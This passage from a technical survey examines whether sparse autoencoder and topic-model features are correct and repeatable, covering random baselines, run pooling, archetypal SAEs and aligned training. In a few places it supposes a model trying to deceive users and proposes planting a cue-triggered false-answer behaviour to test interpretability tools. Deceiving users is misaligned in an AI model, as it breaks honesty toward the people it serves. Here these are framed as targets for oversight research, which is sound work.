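In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs recover known features. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average. They gave the SAEs matching settings of 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. They counted a true feature as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

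They compared TopK with three newer designs. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of inputs rather than within each input, JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka requires small parts of the dictionary to work on their own. When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, and the other two did about as badly, although all three explained about 67% of the variance.

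In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about 3 in a million. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so a user who looked only at the reconstruction would not have known that most of the true features were missing.

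The test may be harsher than real conditions in one respect, because it has five dimensions for each active feature, compared with about 14 in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B. But Korznikov and colleagues expect real features to be harder to recover because they are correlated. They also tried SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. For TopK, the average best cosine similarity with a true feature was 0.64 with 20 active features and 0.83 with 100. The other designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50.

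These experiments compare recovery with reconstruction rather than repeatability, so they do not show that SAEs with different seeds agree on wrong features. In the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, the features that reappeared in nearly every run matched true concepts almost perfectly. That was an easy case, since every activation was a sum of eight equally strong concepts. A full counterpart of the LDA experiment would measure repeatability and recovery on the same data, with realistic concept frequencies and some SAEs with the wrong sparsity setting.

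### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used baselines that should do badly. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B in the usual way, and others in which one part could not learn properly:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting vectors.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
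- A frozen encoder keeps its random vectors, so the SAE can learn only the decoder and the level at which each feature becomes active.

They then ran standard tests of SAE quality. In the probing test, a simple classifier has to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single most useful feature. In the editing test, the experimenters replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at the intended change and at leaving other facts alone. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features:

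| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing such tests does not guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That seems right, but the baselines are weaker than some of the scores suggest. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would leave the other facts alone. Above that level, the frozen decoder achieved only about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement. On Llama 3 8B, the editing test could barely distinguish a trained SAE, which scored 0.527, from a frozen one that explained none of the variance and scored 0.485.

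The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Its encoder learns freely, and a decoder vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a new, perpendicular direction. Its average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE, is therefore not very surprising. When the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only 0.31 with a new direction, probing fell to 0.637 and editing to 0.681. The editing score is still close to the trained SAE's, so the decoder's freedom explains only part of the result. Label scores did distinguish the frozen encoder from the trained SAE, as only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

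The probing scores are harder to dismiss. Guessing would score 0.5, and even the frozen encoder, whose features respond to random directions, reached 0.638. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a given concept by chance. A reviewer who searches a large SAE for the feature that best separates honest from dishonest answers could likewise find one that does so only by chance.

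Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Each condition had only three seeds, so some of the differences that were not significant may also be real. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

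They also consider the objection that SAE features may be meaningful only in groups. They reply that, if so, people should not follow the usual practice of labeling and steering features one at a time. When the classifier could use five features instead of one, the best frozen SAEs still came within 3% to 8% of the trained ones.

### Plausible features in random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced each weight matrix in Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the randomised models, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE, and tested how well the labels predicted which tokens activated the features.

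In the largest model, the label scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The scores for random weights were lower in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector in a trained model, and the scores fell to near chance.

The control suggests that this happens because a word still enters a model with random weights as the same vector every time, so an SAE can find a feature for it. A label such as "the word 'file'" would be accurate and score well, even though the model has learned nothing.

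Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. If $\pi(v)$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v).$$

Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. It rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in the randomised models. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, but it showed a difference that the label scores did not show.

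Defenders of SAEs gave much the same explanation in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One participant noted that single-token features are the easiest to label, and that the random-model examples in the paper's appendix were all single-token features. Another blamed the evaluation method and predicted that features from random networks would prove much worse on inspection.

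The thread also quotes Anthropic's first SAE study, from 2023, in which researchers had already trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the SAE's features responded to single tokens, such as "span" and "file", but the researchers could not make much sense of the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations more structure than the text alone would.

These replies defend SAEs well, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models. But the replies do not show that the average label score is evidence that a model has learned the concepts in question. The reviewer can at least check whether the "deception" feature responds to many different wordings or only to a few words such as "lie" and "deceive".

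Repeatability is more useful than label scores here. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared reliably, but some still had high label scores. A feature that reappears may still be wrong, but checking for repeatability can expose faulty features that have high label scores.

### Real concepts that do not reappear

The opposite mistake is to discard every feature that does not reappear. In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, doing so would have lost a reviewer most of the 20 real concepts that shared a plane.

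Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered these concepts another way. They took the examples in which exactly one unstable feature was active, added that feature's contribution back to the reconstruction error, and clustered the resulting vectors. The cluster centres were substantially closer to the true concepts than the unstable features were. This method requires knowing how many concepts to look for, so it is not yet practical for a real model. But it shows that the data contained information about the concepts that the SAE failed to separate.

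The small average effect of removing unstable features does not justify ignoring them either. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million, and removing it raises the prediction loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.000005. If a second feature is active on 0.44% of tokens, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 0.01, the average rises by 0.000044, almost nine times as much. An overseer may still care far more about the first feature if it is active when the model tries to deceive a user.

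Rare concepts are also hard for an SAE to learn, because they contribute little to the reconstruction error that training minimizes. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the SAEs missed almost all the rare features. A rare concept that has a feature in one run may therefore have none in the next.

This remains an argument because none of these experiments shows that unstable features in real models include rare concepts that matter for safety. Many of the unstable features in GPT-2 seemed to concern only spelling, and how often a feature is active is a poor guide to whether it reappears.

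Two experiments could settle the question. Researchers could repeat the removal test but measure the damage only where the removed feature is active, using transcripts of safety tests as well as ordinary text. They could also train a model to show a known behaviour at several different frequencies and count how many SAE runs contain a feature for it. Discarding unstable features would be fairly safe if features for even the rare versions reappeared reliably, but not if those features appeared in only some runs and strongly affected the behaviour. Until researchers run these experiments, an unstable "deception" feature is best treated as a lead to investigate by other means.

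### A procedure for testing correctness

A team that relies on an SAE can combine three kinds of test:

1. **Simulated data.** Generate activations from known concepts, with roughly the same number of dimensions and range of frequencies as in the real model. Include correlated concepts and some that share a plane. Then train several SAEs and measure both repeatability and recovery. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features, of which 600 reappear in nearly every run. If 540 of those 600 match a true concept but only 100 of the other 400 do, a stable feature is correct 90% of the time and an unstable one 25% of the time. These figures apply to the real model only as far as the simulation resembles it, so it is worth varying the number of active features.

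2. **Planted concepts.** Train a copy of the real model to behave in a known way on a known cue, such as giving false answers whenever a prompt mentions a certain town. Then check how many SAE runs have a feature for the behaviour, not just for the town's name. A planted behaviour may be simpler than one that a model acquires in ordinary training, so a failure to find it is more informative than a success. A cheaper version adds a fixed vector to the activations on chosen tokens before training the SAE. The true direction is then known exactly, but the model itself does not use it.

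3. **Random controls.** Randomise the model's weights, train an SAE on it with the same settings, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for relevant features. Do the same with SAEs that have frozen parts. Korznikov and colleagues recommend using several seeds and reading the gap on each measure separately, instead of giving a single pass or fail.

The fairest comparison for the "deception" feature is the best feature that the same search finds in the random-model SAE. If the random-model feature separates honest from dishonest answers almost as well, the "deception" feature is little evidence that the model has learned anything about deception.

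## Selecting, averaging or pooling runs

An analyst who has repeated a run ten times has ten sets of concepts, but readers usually want one. The analyst can keep a single run, average a result over all ten, or pool the concepts from all ten into a new set. None of these approaches changes the training method.

### Keeping the run with the best fit

The simplest rule is to keep the run with the best objective value, which means the highest likelihood for a topic model or the lowest reconstruction error for an SAE. In the example with three clumps of numbers, this rule would pick the better of the two solutions. It also requires no extra computation, because the software already reports the objective for each run.

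Roberts, Stewart and Tingley (2016), in *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data*, nevertheless advise against relying on the objective. It measures statistical fit, while a social scientist wants interpretable topics that bear on the research question, such as a separate tax topic in the political blogs. The objective seems more useful for discarding runs that clearly went wrong than for choosing among the rest.

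For SAEs, the rule hardly distinguishes between runs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five different sets of starting weights. The SAEs explained 92.0% of the variance on average, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.06 percentage points. The simulations by Korznikov and colleagues also showed that a good fit is weak evidence of correct features.

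### Keeping the most typical run

Instead of the best-fitting run, an analyst can keep the one that most resembles the others. Rieger, Koppers and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability*, developed a method for this called LDAPrototype. It compares every pair of runs as follows:

1. Reduce each topic to its important words, meaning those that make up more than 1/500 of the words assigned to it. In their data this left about 100 words per topic.
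2. Put the topics of both runs together and cluster them by the Jaccard overlap of their important words. The software repeatedly joins the two closest groups, which produces a tree.
3. Cut the tree into clusters so that, as far as possible, each cluster contains exactly one topic from each run.
4. Calculate a similarity score, S-CLOP, from how far the clusters fall short of that ideal.

If a cluster $g$ contains $t_r$ topics from run $r$, and there are $R$ runs, its disparity is

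$$U(g) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}|t_r - 1| \cdot \sum_{r=1}^{R} t_r.$$

With two runs, a cluster with one topic from each has a disparity of 0, and a topic on its own has a disparity of 0.5. A cluster with two topics from one run and one from the other has a disparity of 1.5, so it is better to split it into a pair and a single topic. For runs with $K$ topics each, the similarity is

$$\text{S-CLOP} = 1 - \frac{\sum_g U(g)}{K(R-1)}.$$

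Suppose two runs with 50 topics each form 44 pairs and leave 12 topics unpaired. The total disparity is 6, and S-CLOP is $1 - 6/50 = 0.88$. For two runs, S-CLOP is therefore the share of topics that are in a pair. The rule sets no minimum similarity for a pair, so two leftover topics with little in common can still be paired, which may make the runs look more alike than they are.

LDAPrototype then keeps the run with the highest average similarity to all the others. To test it, Rieger and colleagues fitted LDA with 50 topics to 7,657 articles from *USA Today*. They made 100 sets of 100 runs, chose the most typical run from each set, and measured how similar the 100 chosen runs were to one another. They also repeated the selection with fewer candidates from each set. The table gives the lowest and highest average similarity of any run to the others in its comparison:

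| Candidates per selection | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.796 | 0.877 |
| 10 | 0.842 | 0.880 |
| 50 | 0.862 | 0.895 |
| 100 | 0.872 | 0.902 |

Without selection, an unlucky analyst could get a run in which only about 40 of the 50 topics matched a topic in a typical other run. Choosing from 10 candidate runs raised this worst case to about 42 but barely changed the best case, so the main benefit is avoiding unusually poor runs. Rieger and colleagues recommend at least 50 candidates but say 10 already help considerably. Even with 100 candidates, about five topics in the best run had no match in another run, on average.

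The chosen run therefore still contains accidental topics, and readers cannot identify them from its word lists. Rieger and colleagues illustrate this with four runs: the two most typical of the 100 chosen runs, the least typical of the 100, and an ordinary run that was among the worst in its set. Each of the two most typical runs had one topic that did not cluster with any topic from the other three runs, and the ordinary run had four.

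Typical runs can also share the same error. If most searches end in the same poor local optimum, LDAPrototype will choose a run from that group, even if a few runs found something better. If half the runs have a broad economic topic and the other half have narrower ones, the analyst will see only one version. The analyst can use the same runs to count how often each topic reappears. Printing that rate beside each topic in the chosen run takes little extra work and removes much of the danger.

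Selecting a typical run would probably help less with SAEs. For each of their five Gemma SAEs, Gadgil and colleagues calculated the average best cosine between its features and those of the other four. The mean was 0.581, with a confidence interval of ±0.0006. When a run has thousands of features, chance differences in individual features largely average out, so no run is noticeably more typical than another.

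### Averaging over runs

Averaging the topics themselves across runs doesn't work because the order in which each run numbers them is arbitrary. If topic 1 is about law in one run and sport in another, their average is a topic about neither. With enough runs, every averaged topic would approach the same mixture of all the topics.

Matching the topics first solves the numbering problem, but not real disagreement. Suppose one run has a broad economic topic and another has a topic about taxes, and a one-to-one rule pairs them:

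| | tax | budget | bank | mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad topic, run 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tax topic, run 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The averaged topic is mostly about taxes with a little banking, and neither run produced it. The same can happen with decoder vectors. If two paired vectors have a cosine of 0.10, their average points about 42 degrees away from each.

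It is safe to average quantities that do not depend on how a run numbers or divides its concepts. One such quantity is the probability of a word in a document. Each run calculates it by summing over all its topics, so their order makes no difference. The average over $R$ runs is

$$\bar P(w \mid d) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k}\theta^{(r)}_{d,k}\,\beta^{(r)}_{k,w}.$$

Averaging also tends to improve the prediction. Suppose one run gives a word a probability of 0.01, another gives it 0.04, and the word then occurs. Researchers often score such predictions by perplexity, which for a single word is 1 divided by its predicted probability, so lower is better. The two runs score 100 and 25, with a geometric mean of 50. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.025, which scores 40. The averaged prediction never scores worse than the geometric mean of the runs' scores, because the average of several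 probabilities is never smaller than their geometric mean. It can still be worse than the best single run, but the analyst usually doesn't know in advance which run that is.

In *Sometimes Average is Best*, Nguyen, Boyd-Graber and Resnik (2014) tested averaging on reviews of hotels, restaurants and films. They fitted LDA with Gibbs sampling, which keeps randomly changing the topic assignments instead of settling on one answer. They saved ten states from the second half of the training and used each to predict held-out words. On all three collections, averaging the ten sets of predictions gave significantly lower perplexity than the common shortcut of using only the final state.

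They repeated the test with a version of LDA that also predicts each review's star rating. With a single saved state, its predictions were significantly worse than those of two standard regression methods that used word frequencies. With several states, it matched those methods on hotel reviews and beat them on restaurant and film reviews. A researcher who used only one state would have wrongly concluded that the topic model was worse.

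However, the ten states all came from one training run and probably stayed near the same local optimum. Averaging them reduces random error but doesn't show whether a new seed would reach a different optimum. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that averaged over separately started runs and also got better predictions. Separate runs take longer, but they include the variation between seeds.

For an SAE, the equivalent quantity is the reconstruction. Gadgil and colleagues show that the expected reconstruction error equals the error of the average reconstruction over all possible seeds plus the variation between seeds. Averaging $J$ independent SAEs divides the variation by $J$ but leaves the first term unchanged, so averaging eight runs removes seven-eighths of the variation.

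This makes it possible to estimate $V$, the part of the error due to variation between seeds. On Gemma 2 2B, averaging eight SAEs reduced the mean squared error from 716.7 to 234.1. Averaging eight SAEs removes seven-eighths of $V$, so $\tfrac{7}{8}V = 482.6$ and $V \approx 552$, or 77% of the original error. The same calculation gives 29% for Pythia-160M and 18% for a one-layer model called GELU-1L. The benefit of averaging can therefore vary widely between models and types of SAE.

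Analysts can also average how often two documents share a topic. Suppose five runs each assign four articles to their largest topic. The table shows the share of runs in which each pair had the same one:

| | Tax | Budget | Bank | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | – | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Budget | 100% | – | 40% | 0% |
| Bank | 40% | 40% | – | 20% |
| Football | 0% | 0% | 20% | – |

The articles on tax and the budget are grouped together with every seed, while the grouping of the article on banks varies. The analyst learns this without matching any topics. If documents usually mix several topics, a better measure than the yes-or-no answer is $\sum_k \theta_{a,k}\theta_{b,k}$, the chance that a random word from document $a$ and one from document $b$ belong to the same topic. This sum also does not depend on how the topics are numbered.

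The table grows quickly with the number of documents. The 11,527 New York Times articles from 2003 that Belford and colleagues used would form about 66 million pairs. The table also contains no topics to name unless the analyst clusters the documents again.

### Pooling topics

Pooling combines the concepts from several runs into one new set. In *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs*, Mäntylä, Claes and Farooq (2018) sort the topics from all runs into as many clusters as a single run has topics, so 20 runs with 20 topics each give 400 topics in 20 clusters. They then score each cluster's stability, for which they recommend rank-biased overlap. The reader gets a list as long as a single run's, with scores that show which topics to trust. But every topic has to go into some cluster, so accidental topics are grouped with real ones and can lower those clusters' scores.

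Belford and colleagues combine runs by factorising twice. They first run non-negative matrix factorisation 100 times with different seeds. Each run produces a table with one row per topic and one column per word. They stack the rows from every run into one table and factorise it to get the final topics. They then multiply the original word counts by the final topics to get each document's topic weights.

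This can handle the broad and narrow economic topics better than averaging. In the table above, the broad topic is an equal mix of the tax topic and a topic about banks and mortgages. If other runs contain the two narrow topics, the second factorisation can rebuild the topics of every run from those two alone. Whether it does depends partly on how many final topics the analyst allows.

The method made the topics much more repeatable on most of the ten collections. For New York Times articles from 2003, the average overlap of the top ten words rose from 0.76 for single runs to 0.99 for repetitions of the whole procedure. For articles from 1999, it rose less, from 0.72 to 0.82. The final topics can still vary because each repetition starts from 100 new random runs.

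Belford and colleagues therefore also tried a version without random starting values. It divides the documents into ten parts, leaves out each part in turn, and calculates the starting values from the rest. Ten rounds of this give 100 models to combine. The overlap was at least 0.99 on nine collections and 0.93 on the tenth, a noisy set of newsgroup posts.

A single factorisation with calculated starting values was a strong competitor to the combined version. It scored 1.00 on eight of the ten collections and took about 5 seconds on the 2003 articles, compared with 539 seconds for the combined version. But it scores this high mainly because it starts from nearly the same place each time, so we can learn little about the topics from its score. The combined version at least shows that the topics persist when the documents change slightly.

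Neither method reliably gave more accurate topics. Belford and colleagues compared the document groups with human-assigned categories and found no significant difference between the five methods they tested. On the 1999 articles, LDA agreed best with the human categories, with a normalised mutual information score of 0.64, although its topics were the least repeatable. The combined version scored 0.51, and the single factorisation with calculated starting values scored 0.49.

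### Pooling SAE features

Averaging the reconstructions of several SAEs also pools their features. Gadgil and colleagues prove that the average of eight SAEs is equivalent to one large SAE that contains all their features, with each activation strength divided by eight. They call this naive bagging, after a standard way of combining predictive models. They also test boosting, which trains each new SAE to reconstruct the error left by the earlier ones and then adds the reconstructions together.

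These are the results for Gemma 2 2B. The expanded SAE is a single SAE with as many features as the eight smaller ones combined. "Best cosine" is the average best cosine between a feature and the features of four repetitions of the same method:

| | Explained variance | Best cosine | Training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single SAE | 0.920 | 0.581 | 11 hours |
| Expanded SAE | 0.948 | 0.268 | 60 hours |
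| Bagging, 8 SAEs | 0.974 | 0.633 | 89 hours |
| Boosting, 8 SAEs | 0.995 | 0.583 | 125 hours |

Both methods improved reconstruction, and boosting left very little error. Both were also far more repeatable than the expanded SAE, although Liu's results suggest that large dictionaries may need longer training before their features stabilize.

Bagging raised the best cosine by only 0.05 over a single SAE, probably because each feature in a bagged set can be matched against features from 32 other SAEs instead of four. Bagging doesn't change the features themselves, so the gain probably doesn't mean that they became more repeatable. Boosting had the same advantage in matching but scored only 0.002 higher than a single SAE, which suggests that the features from its later rounds are less repeatable. Gadgil and colleagues found that these features tend to be more specific than those from the first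 round.

Bagging also creates near-copies of features, which can weaken interventions. If all eight SAEs have a "deception" feature, removing one copy takes away only about an eighth of their combined contribution. This effect showed up in a test that removes the features most related to one concept and checks whether this affects a classifier for that concept more than classifiers for others. On Pythia-160M, the score was 0.264 for a single SAE, 0.016 with bagging and 0.270 with boosting. Bagging also lowered the score on the other two models tested. A reviewer who intervenes on a bagged set should first find all the copies.

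Gerasimov and colleagues remove the copies before building a new SAE:

1. Go through the features of all the source SAEs in order. Keep a feature only if its cosine with every feature already kept is below 0.7.
2. Estimate how often each feature in the resulting pool reappears across the source SAEs.
3. Use the 16,384 features that reappear most often as the starting point for a new SAE of ordinary size.
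4. Train the new SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens. Each source SAE had 1 billion.

The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. A modest number of source SAEs was enough for stable features to dominate the selection. An SAE that started instead from the features that reappeared least often did worse than one trained from random starting values for the same short time.

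The new SAE did about as well as an ordinary one on other tests. It had a higher average label score (0.850 against 0.818) and was better at detecting concepts with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656). It scored slightly lower on two tests that involve removing features (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107). Earlier results suggested that users had to give up some reconstruction quality to get repeatable features. This experiment on GPT-2 shows that they can avoid that trade-off by training several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues note that it does not show how to avoid it in a single training run.

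One weakness of the procedure is that the pool depends on the order in which the software goes through the features. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. If the software starts with the one at 0 degrees, it drops the one at 40 and keeps the one at 80. If it starts with the one at 40, it drops both others.

The brief training in the last step also made some features less repeatable. In one example, every selected feature had a reappearance rate of at least about 0.3 before this training, but some had lower rates afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction. The original rates therefore no longer apply, and the features in the finished SAE need new estimates.

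### Choosing by purpose

If people are going to read the concepts, they need one manageable set. For a topic model, a good choice is to report the most typical of at least ten runs and list each topic's reappearance rate. One LDA run on the 2003 New York Times articles took about 7.6 minutes, so ten runs in sequence would take about 76 minutes. LDAPrototype would then need to compare 45 pairs of runs. For an SAE, pooling the concepts from several runs and removing duplicates seems better than choosing a typical run. Nearly all the computation is in training the source SAEs, which can be done in parallel.

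For prediction, averaging is the better choice because it doesn't require matching concepts between runs or committing to one run's concepts. A reviewer could train a classifier for dishonest answers on the features of each SAE and average the classifiers' scores. Averaging ten independent runs removes 90% of the variance between seeds, so further runs add little. The individual scores are still worth checking, because an average of 0.5 could mean that every classifier was unsure, or that half were certain the answer was dishonest and half were certain it was honest. Averaging is also slower, because every SAE has to run on each new text. In the Gemma experiment, a pass through eight bagged SAEs took 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one.

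Searching for rare concepts calls for a pool that keeps everything except duplicates. Selecting the most repeatable features would discard exactly the ones that the search is meant to find. If a concept has a feature in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent runs contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If a concept appears in 10% of runs, ten runs give a 65% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance takes 29 runs. Training 29 SAEs like those of Gadgil and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B would take about 13 days on one GPU.

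Each run also adds false leads. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, each SAE had about 1,600 unstable features, so ten runs would contribute around 16,000, nearly as many as a whole dictionary. Many would concern only spelling, and some would seem relevant to deception by chance. The comparison with a random model is therefore especially important, and it should use an equally large pool from that model.

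## Changing the training so that runs agree

Selecting and pooling both work with finished runs that disagree. An analyst can also change the training so that separate runs end up closer together, and the easiest thing to control is where the search starts.

The simplest way to make runs agree is to fix the random seed. Every run then returns the same concepts, but they are as arbitrary as before. In the earlier example about tax, banks and troops, a program that always used the first set of starting values would find a "tax and bank" topic every time, although the documents support grouping "bank" with "troops" equally well. Fixing the seed is still good practice because it lets other people check the calculation, but the agreement it produces isn't evidence about the concepts. The same is true of any other fixed starting point, unless there is reason to expect it to give a better answer.

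### Starting points for topic models

The anchor-word method offers such a reason. For each word, the software lists how often every other word appears in the same documents, as proportions. An anchor word occurs in only one topic, so its list describes the words that accompany that topic. Every other word's list is a weighted average of the anchor words' lists. In the earlier example of law and tennis topics, "verdict" and "racket" are anchor words, while "court" has a probability of 0.4 in the law topic and 0.2 in the tennis topic. If both topics are equally common, two-thirds of the occurrences of "court" come from the law topic, so its list is two-thirds that of "verdict" plus one-third that of "racket". The anchor words' lists are the corners of a shape that contains all the other lists. The software can find these corners without using random numbers, by repeatedly picking the list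 farthest from those it already has.

Hosseiny Marani and Baumer describe tests in which the structural topic model started from the output of a spectral method of this kind. The final fit was better and varied less between runs than with random starts. They point out that these tests did not compare the topics' top words with those of other models, so it is unknown whether the word lists people read also improved.

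In *A high-reproducibility and high-accuracy method for automated topic classification*, Lancichinetti and colleagues build a network by linking words that appear together more often than chance would produce. They then look for densely connected groups and use each one as a first guess at a topic, which they refine with ordinary fitting. They report more accurate and more repeatable topics than standard LDA software gave.

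A starting point calculated from the data can still be sensitive to small changes in the documents. If two words are almost equally extreme, removing a few documents may change which one becomes the anchor. An analyst would never see this by rerunning the same program on the same documents, so they should also rerun it with some documents left out, as Belford and colleagues did.

Other methods change how the model is fitted. Granulated LDA gives neighbouring words the same topic, and the topics from three runs overlapped more when each topic covered a wider stretch of text. Hosseiny Marani and Baumer warn that a fitting method can make topics more stable while moving them further from the true ones.

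*User-directed Non-Disruptive Topic Model Update for Effective Exploration of Dynamic Content* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2015) turned users' feedback about topics into constraints on pairs of documents. *Improving Topic Model Stability for Effective Document Exploration* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2016) built stability constraints into the training and tested the result with users. Such constraints make sense for people who have learned to navigate a collection by its topics and don't want them to change with every update. But if training forces the topics to stay the same, their stability doesn't show that the documents support them.

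SAEs can have the same problem. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) mentions a method that trains two SAEs side by side and penalises differences between them. The two SAEs are then no longer independent, so finding a feature in both is a much weaker test of that feature.

### Archetypal SAEs and the shared start

The best-known attempt to make SAEs repeatable comes from research on image models. An ordinary decoder vector can point anywhere, including in directions where there are no activations. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict it to weighted averages of real data. They first sort the activations into 32,000 clusters with a standard method, k-means, and put the cluster centres in the rows of a matrix $C$. The decoder vectors are then the rows of

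$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. With two centres at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, for example, $WC$ can only place a decoder vector on the line segment between them. $\Lambda$ lets each vector move a short distance away, up to $\delta$. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but keeps $C$ fixed.

Archetypal SAEs seemed to make features repeatable with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. On DINOv2, an image model from Meta, the average cosine between matched decoder vectors was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK, and they explained 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5%. Two older matrix-factorisation methods were about as repeatable but explained only 55% and 67%.

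The flaw is that every run starts with the same decoder vectors, as Brzozowski and Chung showed. The code sets $W$ to the identity matrix, which makes the decoder vectors equal to the shared cluster centres. Only the encoder weights and the order of the data vary between runs.

They then separated the effect of the starting point from that of the constraint. On DINOv2, the average cosine distance between runs was 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with random starts, 0.243 for archetypal SAEs, and 0.068 for ordinary SAEs that started from the cluster centres. In this test, the shared start made the runs more similar, while the constraint made them somewhat less so.

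They propose plotting the distance between two runs throughout training as a check. On Pythia-160m, ordinary TopK runs with random starts began far apart, and the distance between them fell to about 0.17 after 50 million tokens. For archetypal runs with the usual start, the distance was zero the whole time, so they never had to converge. When Brzozowski and Chung gave each archetypal run its own random weights, the distance fell from 0.88 to about 0.35. Separate runs can therefore converge under the constraint, but they did so more slowly than without it.

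This seems to settle the main claim against archetypal SAEs, although the tests were narrow. They used pictures of rabbits and one layer of a small language model, with default settings. Liu's results also suggest that 50 million tokens may be too few for decoder vectors to stabilize. On the other hand, even the runs with random weights shared their cluster centres. K-means can reach different local optima, as it did when it gave two different answers for the three clumps of numbers, so a stricter test would recompute the centres for each run.

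The second part of the dispute concerns the cosine. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which would remove the shared offset that inflates cosines. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code, and the DINOv2 cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.298 with one another before centring. The original paper reports that the archetypal dictionary had a stable rank of 5.9, compared with 142 for TopK, so about a sixth of its vectors' total squared length lay along a single direction. Fel and colleagues interpret the low rank as meaningful structure, but a shared offset would also lower it.

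The original paper also has evidence for archetypal SAEs that the shared start does not explain. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each and tested whether single features could be used to identify which objects were present. Archetypal SAEs were right 94% to 96% of the time and TopK SAEs 81% to 83%. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of possible objects, so the gap is larger than it looks. Brzozowski and Chung make no claim about the method's value beyond repeatability. But the method may be difficult to use. *Beyond SAEs* leaves archetypal SAEs out of its comparison because attempts to run them stably failed.

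### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Brzozowski and Chung propose a remedy called aligned training. In an ordinary SAE, the encoder row $e$ that detects a feature and the decoder vector $d$ that adds it can diverge. In existing SAEs, they found that the inner product $e \cdot d$ was close to 1 for many features and close to 0 for many others. Features with a higher inner product tended to have a closer match in another SAE (correlation 0.65).

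There is a simple reason to want the value 1. Suppose an activation consists of one feature with strength $s$, so that it equals $sd$. The encoder then reads $e \cdot sd = s(e \cdot d)$, which is the right strength only if $e \cdot d = 1$. Aligned training enforces this by calculating the encoder row from a freely trained vector $a$:

$$e = a + \frac{1 - a \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\, d.$$

If $d = (1, 0)$ and $a = (0.3, 0.5)$, the encoder row becomes $(1, 0.5)$. The second number remains free, so the encoder can still correct for overlap with other features. An older method, weight tying, sets $e$ equal to $d$, so the encoder can't make this correction. Weight tying gave worse reconstructions in their tests.

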